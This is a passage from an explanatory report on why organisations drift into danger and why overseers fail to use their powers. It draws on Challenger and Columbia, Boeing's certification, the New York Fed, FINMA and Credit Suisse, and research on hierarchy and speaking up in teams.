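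According to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book came out in 1996 was groupthink, in which a group values harmony so highly that its members stop criticising its plans. Groupthink may help to explain the silence at the end of the conference, but it fits poorly with the hours of open argument beforehand.

### Practical drift and the safety boundary

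Two other theories explain how sensible people can end up in danger without deciding to take a large risk. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, developed the idea of practical drift in a 2000 book. He studied an April 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

Practical drift is the slow separation of what people do from the written procedures. Planners write rules for a whole operation, but each unit finds that some of them don't suit its daily work and adapts them. The adaptations work, so they become routine. They become dangerous when units that normally work apart suddenly depend on one another, because each assumes the others still follow the original rules. In Iraq, the helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies and identification codes, and the crew of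 the radar plane controlling the airspace did not compensate for the differences. None of these habits had caused a disaster before.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a more general model in 1997. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and staff save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push work towards accidents. People usually notice overspending and exhaustion long before they notice how near they are to an accident, especially if several layers of protection hide the effect of losing one. Safety campaigns push back, but the pressures to cut costs and save effort continue after a campaign ends.

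The three accounts lead an investigator to look for different things:

| | Normalisation of deviance | Practical drift | Rasmussen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The official view of which risks are acceptable | Daily practice, while the written rules stay the same | How close work comes to the limit of safety |
| Main cause | Earlier acceptances become the standard for later ones | Rules do not fit local work | Pressure to save money and effort |
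| When danger should grow | After repeated warnings without a disaster | When separate groups suddenly rely on one another | When budgets shrink or workloads rise |
| What should reveal it | Comparing today's limits with the original ones | Comparing practice with the written rules | Measuring how much of the safety margin remains |

An auditor who only checked compliance might catch practical drift but would probably have passed the shuttle's boosters, because the engineers were following procedures for accepting risk. Rasmussen's model explains why NASA kept flying while it looked for a permanent repair, but not why engineers came to believe that the damage was tolerable. The tap in the aircraft factory fits Snook's and Rasmussen's accounts better than Vaughan's, because everyone still officially regarded the tool as forbidden and workers used it when they had quotas to meet.

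The theories can also be too flexible. Almost any accident follows some cost pressure and some departure from the rules, so an investigator who starts with Rasmussen's or Snook's theory will usually find evidence for it. Researchers could test the theories more rigorously by using them to predict which teams will have accidents.

### What changed before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot air entered through the hole during re-entry and melted the wing's structure.

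NASA made real reforms after Challenger. It moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters and set up a central safety office. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* declared the personnel and organisational changes complete. But the Rogers Commission had wanted the safety office to have direct authority across the agency, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains that each space centre instead kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Over the following years, the government squeezed the shuttle's budget, which lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA also cut safety staff and gave more work to contractors.

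NASA's handling of the foam followed much the same sequence as its handling of the O-rings. The design did not allow for debris strikes, but the shuttle kept surviving them, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. A reform introduced after Challenger made this easier. NASA had begun to classify familiar problems as "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones, and foam became one of the familiar problems. In October 2002 an unusually large piece of foam damaged a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones of its kind and eventually postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

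The engineers who worried about Columbia had days to investigate, unlike those at Thiokol. They wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled an early request to the Defense Department and apologised that it had not gone through proper channels. Managers then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how. The engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the wing was damaged, so, like the Thiokol engineers, they had to prove danger without the means to do it. They said nothing when the head of the mission management team asked whether anyone had anything to add.

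In the Columbia case, managers also broke rules in a way that Vaughan did not find in the Challenger case. They held the more junior engineers to the proper channels, but their own management team did not meet on its regular schedule and let status and informal influence shape its decisions.

The Board's comparison of the two accidents supports Vaughan's theory but does not independently confirm it, because she worked for the Board and helped write the chapter containing the comparison. The Board's strongest evidence is that NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, over problems it recognised as dangerous, such as faulty wiring. That makes it harder to blame both accidents on a simple preference for speed, although tight budgets may have influenced which dangers NASA recognised. NASA later created an independent technical authority.

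### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Accident investigators know which warning mattered, while the people they study had to pick it out from many others. The history of the O-rings is a good example. The Rogers Commission drew two graphs of damage against temperature. The first included only flights with damaged seals, and it shows no obvious pattern, since damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The second included the undamaged flights as well. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

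7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300, so the engineers had better evidence than they realised. Vaughan says that nobody thought to draw the second graph that night. But the graph answers a question that investigators chose after the accident, when they already suspected the cold. It also shows that cold made damage more likely, not that it would destroy the shuttle, since every flight with damage had returned safely.

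A more serious difficulty is that researchers usually look for drift after a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites a study by the sociologist Barry Turner of 85 accidents and disasters, all of which followed a long period in which people ignored or misread warnings. The study leaves out organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm. If nine in ten organisations had come to accept warning signs, whether or not they later had a disaster, that acceptance would not help predict which ones would have one.

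Vaughan called for comparisons across different kinds of organisation. A closer comparison is possible within the shuttle programme. Before every launch, engineers had to declare each component an acceptable risk, and they must have accepted many anomalies that never hurt anyone. Tracing these anomalies alongside the O-ring and foam problems, from the first report onwards, would show whether the harmless cases involved less drift from the original design or just better luck.

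## Why do overseers with formal powers fail to use them?

Overseers often leave their powers unused because they depend on the people they oversee for information, goodwill or pay, or because their own superiors want to avoid a confrontation. Some have good reasons to hold back, or lack powers that outsiders assume they have. The central safety office NASA set up after Challenger, for example, had no direct authority over the space centres' own safety staff.

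### Structures for show

In 1977 the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for offices that don't use their formal powers. An organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency. Governments, lenders and customers trust one that has the departments and procedures they expect to see, so managers adopt them. But these structures often fit badly with daily work, and enforcing them would disrupt it. Managers can avoid the disruption and keep the organisation's legitimacy by leaving the structures in place and letting the work go on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

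Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks too closely. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations therefore keep inspection to a minimum and expect people to assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith. Schools, one of their examples, kept careful records of which teachers had certificates and which pupils belonged in which grade, but hardly ever inspected the teaching. Nobody had to lie for this to work, since it is polite for a head to trust a qualified teacher and can seem rude for an inspector to insist on watching the lesson.

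The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law but left managers largely free to run things as they liked. In 2011, Edelman and colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, which found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to set the standard that courts applied to them. Some of the offices did help employees, however, so the presence of one doesn't show whether an employer was complying with the law or only appearing to.

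Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in 2012. If a bank requires two managers to approve every large loan and the second signs without reading, its staff are not following the policy. If both managers read every application carefully and just as many loans go bad, the staff are following the policy but it has no effect. An auditor can catch the first problem by comparing practice with the rule. Catching the second requires measuring results, which is harder and may embarrass whoever designed the rule.

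*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) gives examples from companies that use AI, such as advisory committees without a veto. It also argues that adding layers of oversight can weaken control, because each layer takes a share of the authority and nobody has enough to act. The paper proposes this idea for research and offers no data to test it.

Decoupling can explain almost any disappointing institution after the event. It also describes organisations, so it doesn't explain why a particular official did not use a power they held. The official may have been afraid, badly informed or right to wait.

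### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner design, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to select them and manage their work. The engineers were still supposed to act for the FAA, and could refuse to find that a design met the regulations. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

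These employees therefore answered to both the FAA, which gave them their authority, and Boeing, which controlled their pay, deadlines and chances of promotion.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated. Its final report in 2020 cited an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the company was getting the MAX certified. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. These are high figures for people whose job was to be independent. However, the survey did not measure the effects of the pressure, so we cannot tell from it how many people approved something they would otherwise have refused.

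The committee also found cases in which authorised employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew of this. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between two sensors did not work on most of its MAX aircraft. An authorised employee agreed to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing informed the FAA only after the first crash.

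These employees' motives are harder to establish. They may have feared their managers, or shared Boeing's belief that pilots would cope. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down anything new about the plane, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

Boeing's factory in South Carolina provides more direct evidence of pressure. In 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of about $1.25 million, alleging that managers there had put undue pressure on authorised employees or interfered with their work. Boeing later reorganised the unit. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Social pressure and financial dependence are very hard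 to separate here, because the manager an engineer was afraid to displease also influenced the engineer's pay.

Several FAA specialists thought that the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from flying engine fragments, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that a redesign was impractical. The specialists had used what power they had. Their managers, who had the final say, may have been deferring to Boeing or may have found its argument convincing. Key FAA officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made MCAS, so they could not have been suppressing objections to its power.

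### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. Its examiners can demand a bank's records, criticise its controls and require it to correct problems, but formal penalties need approval from the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked a Columbia Business School professor to work with eight of its senior officials on what it should learn from the crisis. The report was confidential, but a commission investigating the crisis obtained and published it.

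David Beim, a professor and former investment banker, told a Senate subcommittee that he had found officers who were "intensely deferential to their superiors, similar to an army", in an institution that was excessively deferential to the banks (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). He said supervisors looked less aggressively for problems and followed them up less forcefully. They were often afraid to speak up, and the institution placed "huge emphasis on consensus". An examiner who wanted to challenge a bank might therefore first have to disappoint colleagues and superiors.

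Regulatory capture is economists' term for an overly close relationship between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Beim distinguishes between a strong form, in which the regulator gives companies benefits they want, such as protection from competitors, and a weak form, in which it fails to enforce rules they dislike. He found plenty of the weak form at the New York Fed, but no evidence that the Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. Examiners could sincerely want to protect the public and still be timid with bankers.

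Bank examiners failed to use their powers partly because they needed the bankers' help. Around 1980, officials from the New York Fed asked Beim, who was then running investment banking at Bankers Trust, to explain swaps, a new kind of financial contract. After several hours with him, they still had only an elementary understanding. An examiner can force a bank to hand over its data but cannot easily force it to explain them. Bankers may give a friendly examiner a better explanation, so some deference is a sensible way to get information. But an examiner who always protects the relationship can never use that information.

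Beim put more weight on careers. He believed that bright mid-career regulators all had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank and would want to make a good impression. Another 2014 study, by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, casts doubt on this. It found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency. The banks may instead have wanted people who understood strict rules. Lucca worked at the New York Fed, but Beim offered no comparable data for his view. One person interviewed for Beim's 2009 report had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting. That seems too soon to be the result of a plan to win a job at a bank, and more likely to reflect a newcomer noticing how colleagues behaved.

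Beim's work is limited as evidence because he interviewed people at one institution shortly after a disaster and did not compare timid examiners with bold ones. He also acknowledged that almost nobody had foreseen the crisis, so bolder examiners might not have known what to challenge.

In 2011 and 2012, Carmen Segarra, an examiner who worked on Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded dozens of hours of conversations with colleagues before the New York Fed dismissed her. In the excerpts that journalists broadcast, a senior official tells his colleagues he will press Goldman hard over a deal, but is mild when he meets its staff. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. The excerpts may not represent the full recordings, but they show a difference between what an official privately said he would do and how he then acted,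 which surveys can seldom capture.

Overseers sometimes miss examinations for reasons other than deference. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office in London. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had recognised risks in that office but had not carried out a planned examination, and cited competing priorities, staff turnover and poor coordination with another regulator. Beim considered the episode another likely example of weak capture, relying on a news report that a manager had blocked staff from investigating. Both explanations may be true, because a manager with too few staff has to drop some work and may prefer to drop the inquiry that would cause the most trouble.

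### FINMA and Credit Suisse

In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, as customers were withdrawing their money and it was close to insolvency. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, FINMA, had been responsible for supervising it. FINMA could inspect the bank, issue binding rulings, demand extra capital and restrict its business. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) provides these figures for its work on Credit Suisse:

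| Action | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reviews | 2018–2022 | 108 |
| Problems requiring action | 2018–2022 | 382 |
| Problems rated high-risk or critical | 2018–2022 | 113 |
| Preliminary investigations | Since 2012 | 43 |
| Reprimands | Since 2012 | 9 |
| Criminal charges filed | Since 2012 | 16 |
| Completed proceedings against the bank | Since 2012 | 11 |
| Completed proceedings against individuals | Since 2012 | 3 |

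The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes how little Credit Suisse changed in response to FINMA's demands. From 2015 at the latest, FINMA regularly told the bank to report important developments promptly and openly, but the bank did not comply. FINMA repeated some demands for years, usually in letters and very rarely in formal rulings. This resembles Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling, in which staff follow the procedure but it has too little effect.

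FINMA also had a more drastic power. Swiss law requires a bank and its managers to guarantee proper business conduct, and FINMA can withdraw its recognition of that guarantee. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) regretted that FINMA had not done so while the scandals continued. FINMA did open eight proceedings against members of the bank's management between 2012 and 2022. According to the committee, three ended when the people concerned signed waivers, and five were still open in December 2024. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a stop authority at an AI company "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Bankers may similarly have doubted that FINMA would use its power.

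One formal ruling that FINMA did issue helped the bank. Under the old accounting rules, Credit Suisse's parent company could value its many subsidiaries together, offsetting losses on some with gains on others. New rules would require it to value each one separately, which would have reduced its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. In 2017 FINMA granted a "regulatory filter" that let the parent company keep counting the difference as capital.

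FINMA expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion Swiss francs, but it was worth 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019. Birchler (2024), in *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse*, an expert opinion for the inquiry, calculated that without the filter the parent's capital ratio would have been three percentage points lower then and five points lower later. By the third quarter of 2022, the ratio would have been 5 per cent without the filter, well below the legal minimum. With the filter, the parent appeared to have enough capital, so FINMA did not have to order it to raise more while that might still have been fairly easy.

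It is still unclear why FINMA agreed to the filter. FINMA told the Parliamentary Investigation Committee that Credit Suisse had insisted on it in return for accepting another change to the capital rules, but the committee found no evidence of this. Committee member Roger Nordmann nevertheless believed that FINMA had faced an "impossible situation" and had been "pressured" into the filter, according to The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK*. The Swiss National Bank had expressed reservations. FINMA's supervisory board could not object because nobody had told it about the decision, according to the inquiry's findings as reported by Swissinfo (2024).

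Pressure from politicians is better documented. After about 2015, many of them resisted stricter banking rules for fear of making Swiss banks less competitive, and civil servants began to resist them too. The government made several concessions to the big banks against the advice of FINMA and the National Bank. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee also found that political pressure on FINMA had increased and that relations between its chair and the finance minister had deteriorated. As a result, the chair resigned at the end of 2020, in the middle of a second term. Other officials almost certainly noticed. But the committee did not trace any particular letter, ruling or omission to this pressure, so it is a plausible but unproven cause of FINMA's caution.

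FINMA (2023) argued that the legal basis for its supervision had reached its limits. It could not impose fines, had no regime for holding named senior managers responsible and had no general right to publish its proceedings. *PUK-Bericht zur Credit Suisse*, from the business federation economiesuisse, blamed FINMA for not making full use of its powers. Both organisations had an interest in their answers, since a regulator under criticism would like more powers and a business lobby would like fewer new rules. The inquiry gave both views some support. FINMA (2024) welcomed its recommendation of new powers and said it understood the criticism of the filter. But missing powers cannot explain why FINMA wrote letters when it could have issued rulings.

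Financial dependence is a weaker explanation for FINMA than for Boeing's engineers. Supervised companies fund FINMA through levies, but the law sets these, and Credit Suisse could not stop paying if it disliked a ruling. Caution may explain more, because publicly declaring a huge bank's managers unfit could have started the run on deposits that FINMA was there to prevent. The case for caution was strongest in late 2022, when customers were already leaving, and much weaker in 2017 or 2018. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee held the bank's own directors and executives responsible for the crisis and found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused it.

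### What inspectors leave out

Case studies are a poor way to measure how much relationships matter, because each has only one outcome. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill tried to measure this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), using nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries. Private auditors had checked the factories, which supplied international brands, for child labour, unsafe conditions, unpaid overtime and other breaches of codes of conduct. The researchers examined how the number of breaches reported varied with who carried out the audit and who paid for it.

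Auditors reported fewer breaches when a member of the team had audited the same factory before. They may have found it awkward to criticise people they knew and expected to see again. The factories may also have improved between visits, although Short and colleagues tried to account for each factory's audit history. Or returning auditors may have stopped noticing familiar problems, much as the NASA engineers got used to burnt seals, and left them out without meaning to hide anything.

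Reports also contained fewer breaches when the factory, rather than the brand buying its goods, paid for the audit. This would be expected if auditors wanted to keep the factory as a customer, and it is consistent with the finding that emissions inspectors passed more cars at lenient garages. But factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer breaches, but this probably has little to do with pressure. They may have missed more. All-male teams reported fewer breaches than teams that included a woman. Female auditors may have been more thorough, or female factory workers may have been more willing to talk to them about harassment or pregnancy tests. The audit data don't show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned the teams at random and nobody knows how many breaches each factory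 had.

These factors can all affect the same report. A badly trained auditor who knows the factory manager and hopes for another contract has three reasons to report few violations, and a reader cannot tell which of them mattered. Short and colleagues also could not test what happens when an overseer has the power to shut a factory, because the auditors in their study could only report what they found.

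Tired inspectors can seem lenient. In a 2020 study of food-safety inspections in the United States, Ibáñez and Toffel found that inspectors recorded fewer violations as their working day went on. An investigator who saw only the late reports might suspect that restaurant owners had won the inspectors over.

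## When do rank and shared habits help?

Rank helps most when people must act together quickly, the senior person knows more about the problem, and juniors can still pass on what they notice. Shared habits help when a written rule doesn't fit the situation, or when colleagues expect one another to follow the rule. Accident reports contain few examples of rank or habits helping, because they cover only what went wrong.

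### One leader at a time

In *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Klein, Ziegert and colleagues describe an American trauma unit where teams with frequently changing members treat badly injured patients. Three doctors can lead a team: an attending surgeon (a senior specialist), a fellow in advanced training, and a more junior resident. Each can overrule only those ranked below them. But only one leads at a time, and it is often not the most senior.

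One fellow said that seniors give a resident "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". In one case, the attending surgeon sat with a soda about eight feet from the bed while a fellow ran the treatment. When the patient moaned, the surgeon went over, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and returned to his chair.

The ranking settles in advance who decides, so the team doesn't have to argue about it while someone is bleeding. It also follows years of training, so the person who can overrule everyone usually knows most. And because nobody disputes the surgeon's right to take over, the surgeon can risk letting a junior lead. Klein and colleagues explain how a strict ranking can work, but they did not establish that it saves lives, because they did not compare these patients with patients of teams organised differently. The captain at Lubbock, who was the one making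 the mistake, also took over smoothly from a junior.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rank helps people work together. For *The Path to Glory Is Paved With Hierarchy* (2012), Ronay, Greenaway and colleagues used a short exercise to make some participants feel powerful and others powerless. Groups of three that included both did better on a task requiring close cooperation than groups in which everyone felt powerful or everyone felt powerless. The mixture made no difference when members could work separately. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many results that rely on exercises like this, so the finding is suggestive at best.

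### A small average cost

Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able to keep working together (−0.11). With a correlation of −0.08, about 47 per cent of the more hierarchical half of teams would perform above the median, compared with 50 per cent if hierarchy and performance were unrelated.

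The harm seemed to come from conflict. Greer and colleagues found no support for the usual argument that hierarchy improves performance through better coordination. Hierarchy did more harm where people could change places in the ranking and where members had different skills, perhaps because specialists have good reason to dispute decisions made by people who lack their skill. It was more useful when the task was ambiguous, presumably because someone had to say what the team was trying to do. The original paper also reported more harm in teams whose membership changed often, but that result lost its statistical support after the researchers corrected a coding error.

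An average so close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter*, Bunderson, van der Vegt and colleagues (2016) think that researchers have been mixing up different meanings of hierarchy. It can mean that a few people have most of the influence, or that everyone knows whom to defer to, so that influence never runs in a circle. If six people form a line and each influences only the next, the chain is clear, yet nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In a team with one dominant member and five equals, influence is very unequal, and the five may compete with one another for position.

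Bunderson and colleagues asked 457 people in 75 work teams how much each teammate influenced them. Teams with a clear chain of influence had less conflict over how to organise the work. Teams in which a few people held most of the influence had more conflict, but only when the work was complex.

Bunderson and colleagues infer that a clear chain helps because less conflict went with better performance. However, supervisors did not rate teams with clearer chains any higher overall (correlation −0.08), so something must have cancelled out the benefit. Bunderson and colleagues suggest that a clear chain may also cut short useful debate. They collected all their data at about the same time, so conflict may also have broken up the chain.

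They suggest that the best arrangement may combine a clear chain of influence with communication in every direction. A resident interviewed for *How do cultural elements shape speak-up behavior beyond the patient safety context?* (Malik, Azar and colleagues, 2024), a study of a Dutch obstetrics department, wanted much the same. She thought it "a bit nonsense" to treat a gynaecologist with 40 years' experience as her equal, but did not think this should stop her from discussing things with that person. Hays and Li (2021) argue that unequal power makes people hide what they know when respect is also unequal, but makes them share more when members respect one another about equally.

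*The highs and lows of hierarchy in multiteam systems* (2022) reports that, in 76 groups of teams that had to work together, central leadership reduced mental fatigue, which helped members learn, but weakened coordination between teams on the same level. The American helicopters and fighters over Iraq belonged to a strict military hierarchy, and they failed to coordinate with each other.

The trauma unit's habit of passing leadership up and down also has some wider support. *Team hierarchical adaptability* (Abi-Esber, Greer and De Hoogh, 2025) reports five studies in which teams that could shift between flatter and steeper patterns of influence coordinated and performed better than teams that were always flat or always hierarchical. This need not contradict the earlier finding that changeable rankings do harm, because in these studies the formal ranks stayed fixed while influence moved between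 members. A fellow who leads for ten minutes isn't competing for the attending surgeon's job, so the two have less reason to fight.

### More summits and more deaths

Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams*, studied 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. Neither pattern appeared among people climbing alone, which counts against the idea that these countries just produce stronger or more reckless climbers. The results also held after the researchers controlled for the environment, attitudes to risk and other features of the expeditions and countries.

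In INSEAD's *The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations*, the researchers argue that a clear leader helps a team reach the top by reducing quarrels and getting everyone moving together. But climbers must also respond to changing conditions and combine many pieces of information, and people low in the ranking may keep quiet about what they have seen. Rank should therefore help while the plan is sound and hurt once it needs changing, particularly if a junior member has noticed the problem. Expert climbers from 27 countries similarly expected that a hierarchical team would coordinate better but that its members would feel less safe speaking up.

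Expectations are weaker evidence than recordings, and the researchers had no transcripts from the mountain like the flight transcripts Noort and colleagues used. The results could also have a simpler explanation. If a team obeys a determined leader and turns back less often, more of its members will reach the summit and more will be high on the mountain when the weather turns bad. This could happen without better coordination and without juniors holding back useful information.

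If silence causes the extra deaths, a leader could prevent some of them by listening and still reach the summit. If persistence causes both the extra deaths and the extra summits, a safer expedition will have to turn back more often and reach fewer summits.

### When the rule does not fit

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, the job that procedures describe, from work as done. The two always differ somewhat, because the people who write procedures cannot foresee every patient, broken part or short-staffed shift. Staff normally handle what the procedures don't cover with habits they learned from one another.

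Workers sometimes protest by following every rule to the letter, which is called a work-to-rule. The political scientist James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers could bring the city centre to a standstill by obeying the whole traffic code. If strict compliance can halt a service, the service must normally depend on people using their judgement.

These protests are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because the protesters choose the slowest possible reading of each rule. When British railway staff worked to rule in 1972, the Court of Appeal held that they were breaking their contracts, and Lord Denning, one of the judges, said staff had to read the rule book reasonably. Some of the delay came from how staff read the rules and would have occurred even if the rules had been well written.

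A 2008 study of barcode scanning by Ross Koppel and colleagues illustrates both the case for breaking a rule and the danger of doing so. Nurses in five American hospitals were supposed to scan a patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. They overrode the system's alerts for about a tenth of the medications they recorded. Koppel's team identified 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, flat batteries and emergencies. Patients still need their medicine when a scanner cannot read a torn wristband, so a nurse may have good reason to override the system.

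But some nurses dealt with the problem by keeping copies of patients' barcodes on a cart or a doorframe and scanning those. The medicine arrives on time and the computer records a correct scan, but the scan no longer confirms that the right person is in the bed. Mistakes may be so rare that neither the nurse nor the colleagues who copy the method see one for months, so a sensible local fix can gradually make care less safe.

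A nurse who finds the scanner broken might ask the patient's name and date of birth, check them against the prescription and report the fault. This departs from the procedure, but the nurse has replaced the missing check with another that guards against the same danger, and has told someone who can repair the scanner. Similarly, American aviation law allows a pilot in command to break flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the regulator can demand a written report afterwards.

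### Colleagues who enforce the rule

Peer norms can also make people follow a written rule more closely. Hospitals require staff to clean their hands when they have contact with patients, but staff often fail to. In a 2003 study of an American hospital, the odds that staff would wash their hands were about 80 per cent lower when a senior or a peer in the room had not washed theirs. Other researchers used sensors in an intensive care unit to record 47,694 opportunities for hand cleaning over ten days. Staff cleaned their hands on 21 per cent of these opportunities when alone and 28 per cent when colleagues were nearby.

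Neither study can establish that colleagues caused the difference. People in the same room may behave alike because they face the same emergency or the same empty soap dispenser, and several staff may gather around the patients who most obviously need protection.

In a trial published in 2013, Anita Huis and colleagues randomly assigned 67 wards in three Dutch hospitals to one of two programmes to improve hand hygiene. All the wards received education, reminders, feedback and attention to supplies. On some wards, the nurses also set their own targets and agreed to correct one another, while managers and respected colleagues set an example. In the long run, compliance rose from 23 to 46 per cent with the standard programme and from 20 to 53 per cent with the social additions, a gain roughly ten percentage points larger. Because the trial changed the behaviour of managers and colleagues together,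 we cannot tell how much of this difference came from peers alone.

Superiors can help create such norms. Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, has studied safety climate, the shared impression among staff of how much their workplace really values safety when it conflicts with output. In a 2014 experiment, Zohar and Tal Polachek randomly chose some supervisors to receive two feedback sessions on how they talked about safety and production in everyday conversations with their workers. Although the researchers had not changed any safety rules, safety climate and scores from separate safety audits improved in those supervisors' groups. Neither changed in the comparison groups.

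### Three decisions in an operating theatre

An investigator needs to know why someone set a rule aside or gave way to another person. In expert deference, a person gives way because someone else knows more about the matter, and only after passing on any relevant information. In justified adaptation, a person departs from a rule because following it would defeat its purpose or cause a clearly greater harm. In a social override, a person departs from a rule because of a superior's wishes or colleagues' habits, as the working test requires.

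Infection control in heart surgery can involve all of these. For *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, Troughton, Mariano and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 staff at a London hospital group. A cardiac registrar, a surgeon still in training, recalled opening a patient's chest with no preparation and unsterile gloves because the patient's heart had stopped in the operating theatre. This adaptation was justified because the patient was already "essentially dead", whereas an infection might have caused harm days later. A team would have had the same reason to act with no senior surgeon in the room.

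Suppose a surgeon wants one antibiotic for a planned operation and a microbiologist recommends another. If the surgeon gives way, that is expert deference, even though the surgeon is in charge. In a study by Troughton and colleagues, a microbiology consultant said they would challenge a wrong choice of preventive drugs because it was their specialty. The consultant's opinion on how to stitch an artery would deserve much less weight.

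It is a social override if a surgeon skips part of the sterile preparation in a planned operation and a nurse who is supposed to stop this notices but says nothing because the surgeon is very senior. A vascular registrar described colleagues who "will do their way anyway" and said that senior people were harder to challenge. But senior staff did not always get their way in these hospitals. Another registrar described a nurse who never operated but could "cause a fuss" if people did the wrong thing.

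Cases are difficult when a surgeon says there is no time for the full procedure and nobody else can judge whether that is true. The team's later behaviour can help to settle the question. If the emergency was real, the team can still change its gloves, give the antibiotics and record what it left out once the patient's heart is beating again. If the surgeon dismisses these steps too and everyone goes along with it, the emergency no longer explains their behaviour.

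## Which methods get people to speak up and be heard?

Training can get people to speak up more in simulations, but a short course may make no measurable difference. There is much less evidence that such training prevents accidents. The largest gains in real hospitals came from programmes that changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from people speaking up. A warning prevents harm only if someone notices the danger and speaks up, and someone able to act listens and acts. Most methods improve only one or two of these steps.

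### What CRM teaches

Airlines adopted crew resource management (CRM) because poor teamwork was causing crews with good flying skills to crash. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), which gives guidance to American airlines, lists rank, age and gender among the barriers to communication. Crew members learn to ask about a colleague's actions, to argue for the course of action they think best even if it causes conflict, and to cross-check one another. Captains learn to brief a crew in a way that keeps communication open, and everyone practises settling disagreements.

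A course starts in the classroom. Later, a full crew flies a realistic simulated flight in their normal roles, then watches a recording of it with an instructor. The FAA suggests erasing the recordings afterwards so that people will be candid. It also wants pilots' manuals to make clear that nobody will suffer for appropriately questioning another pilot's decision.

Attitudes to teamwork improve after the first course, but the FAA reports that they tend to return to their earlier level without recurrent training. The agency considers it unrealistic to expect a short programme to reverse habits that may have formed over a lifetime.

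### From a hint to taking control

A first officer who has learned to be assertive still has to decide under pressure what to say and how often to repeat it. Escalating scripts settle both in advance. One of the best known, which the retired airline captain Robert Besco proposed in the 1990s, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency.
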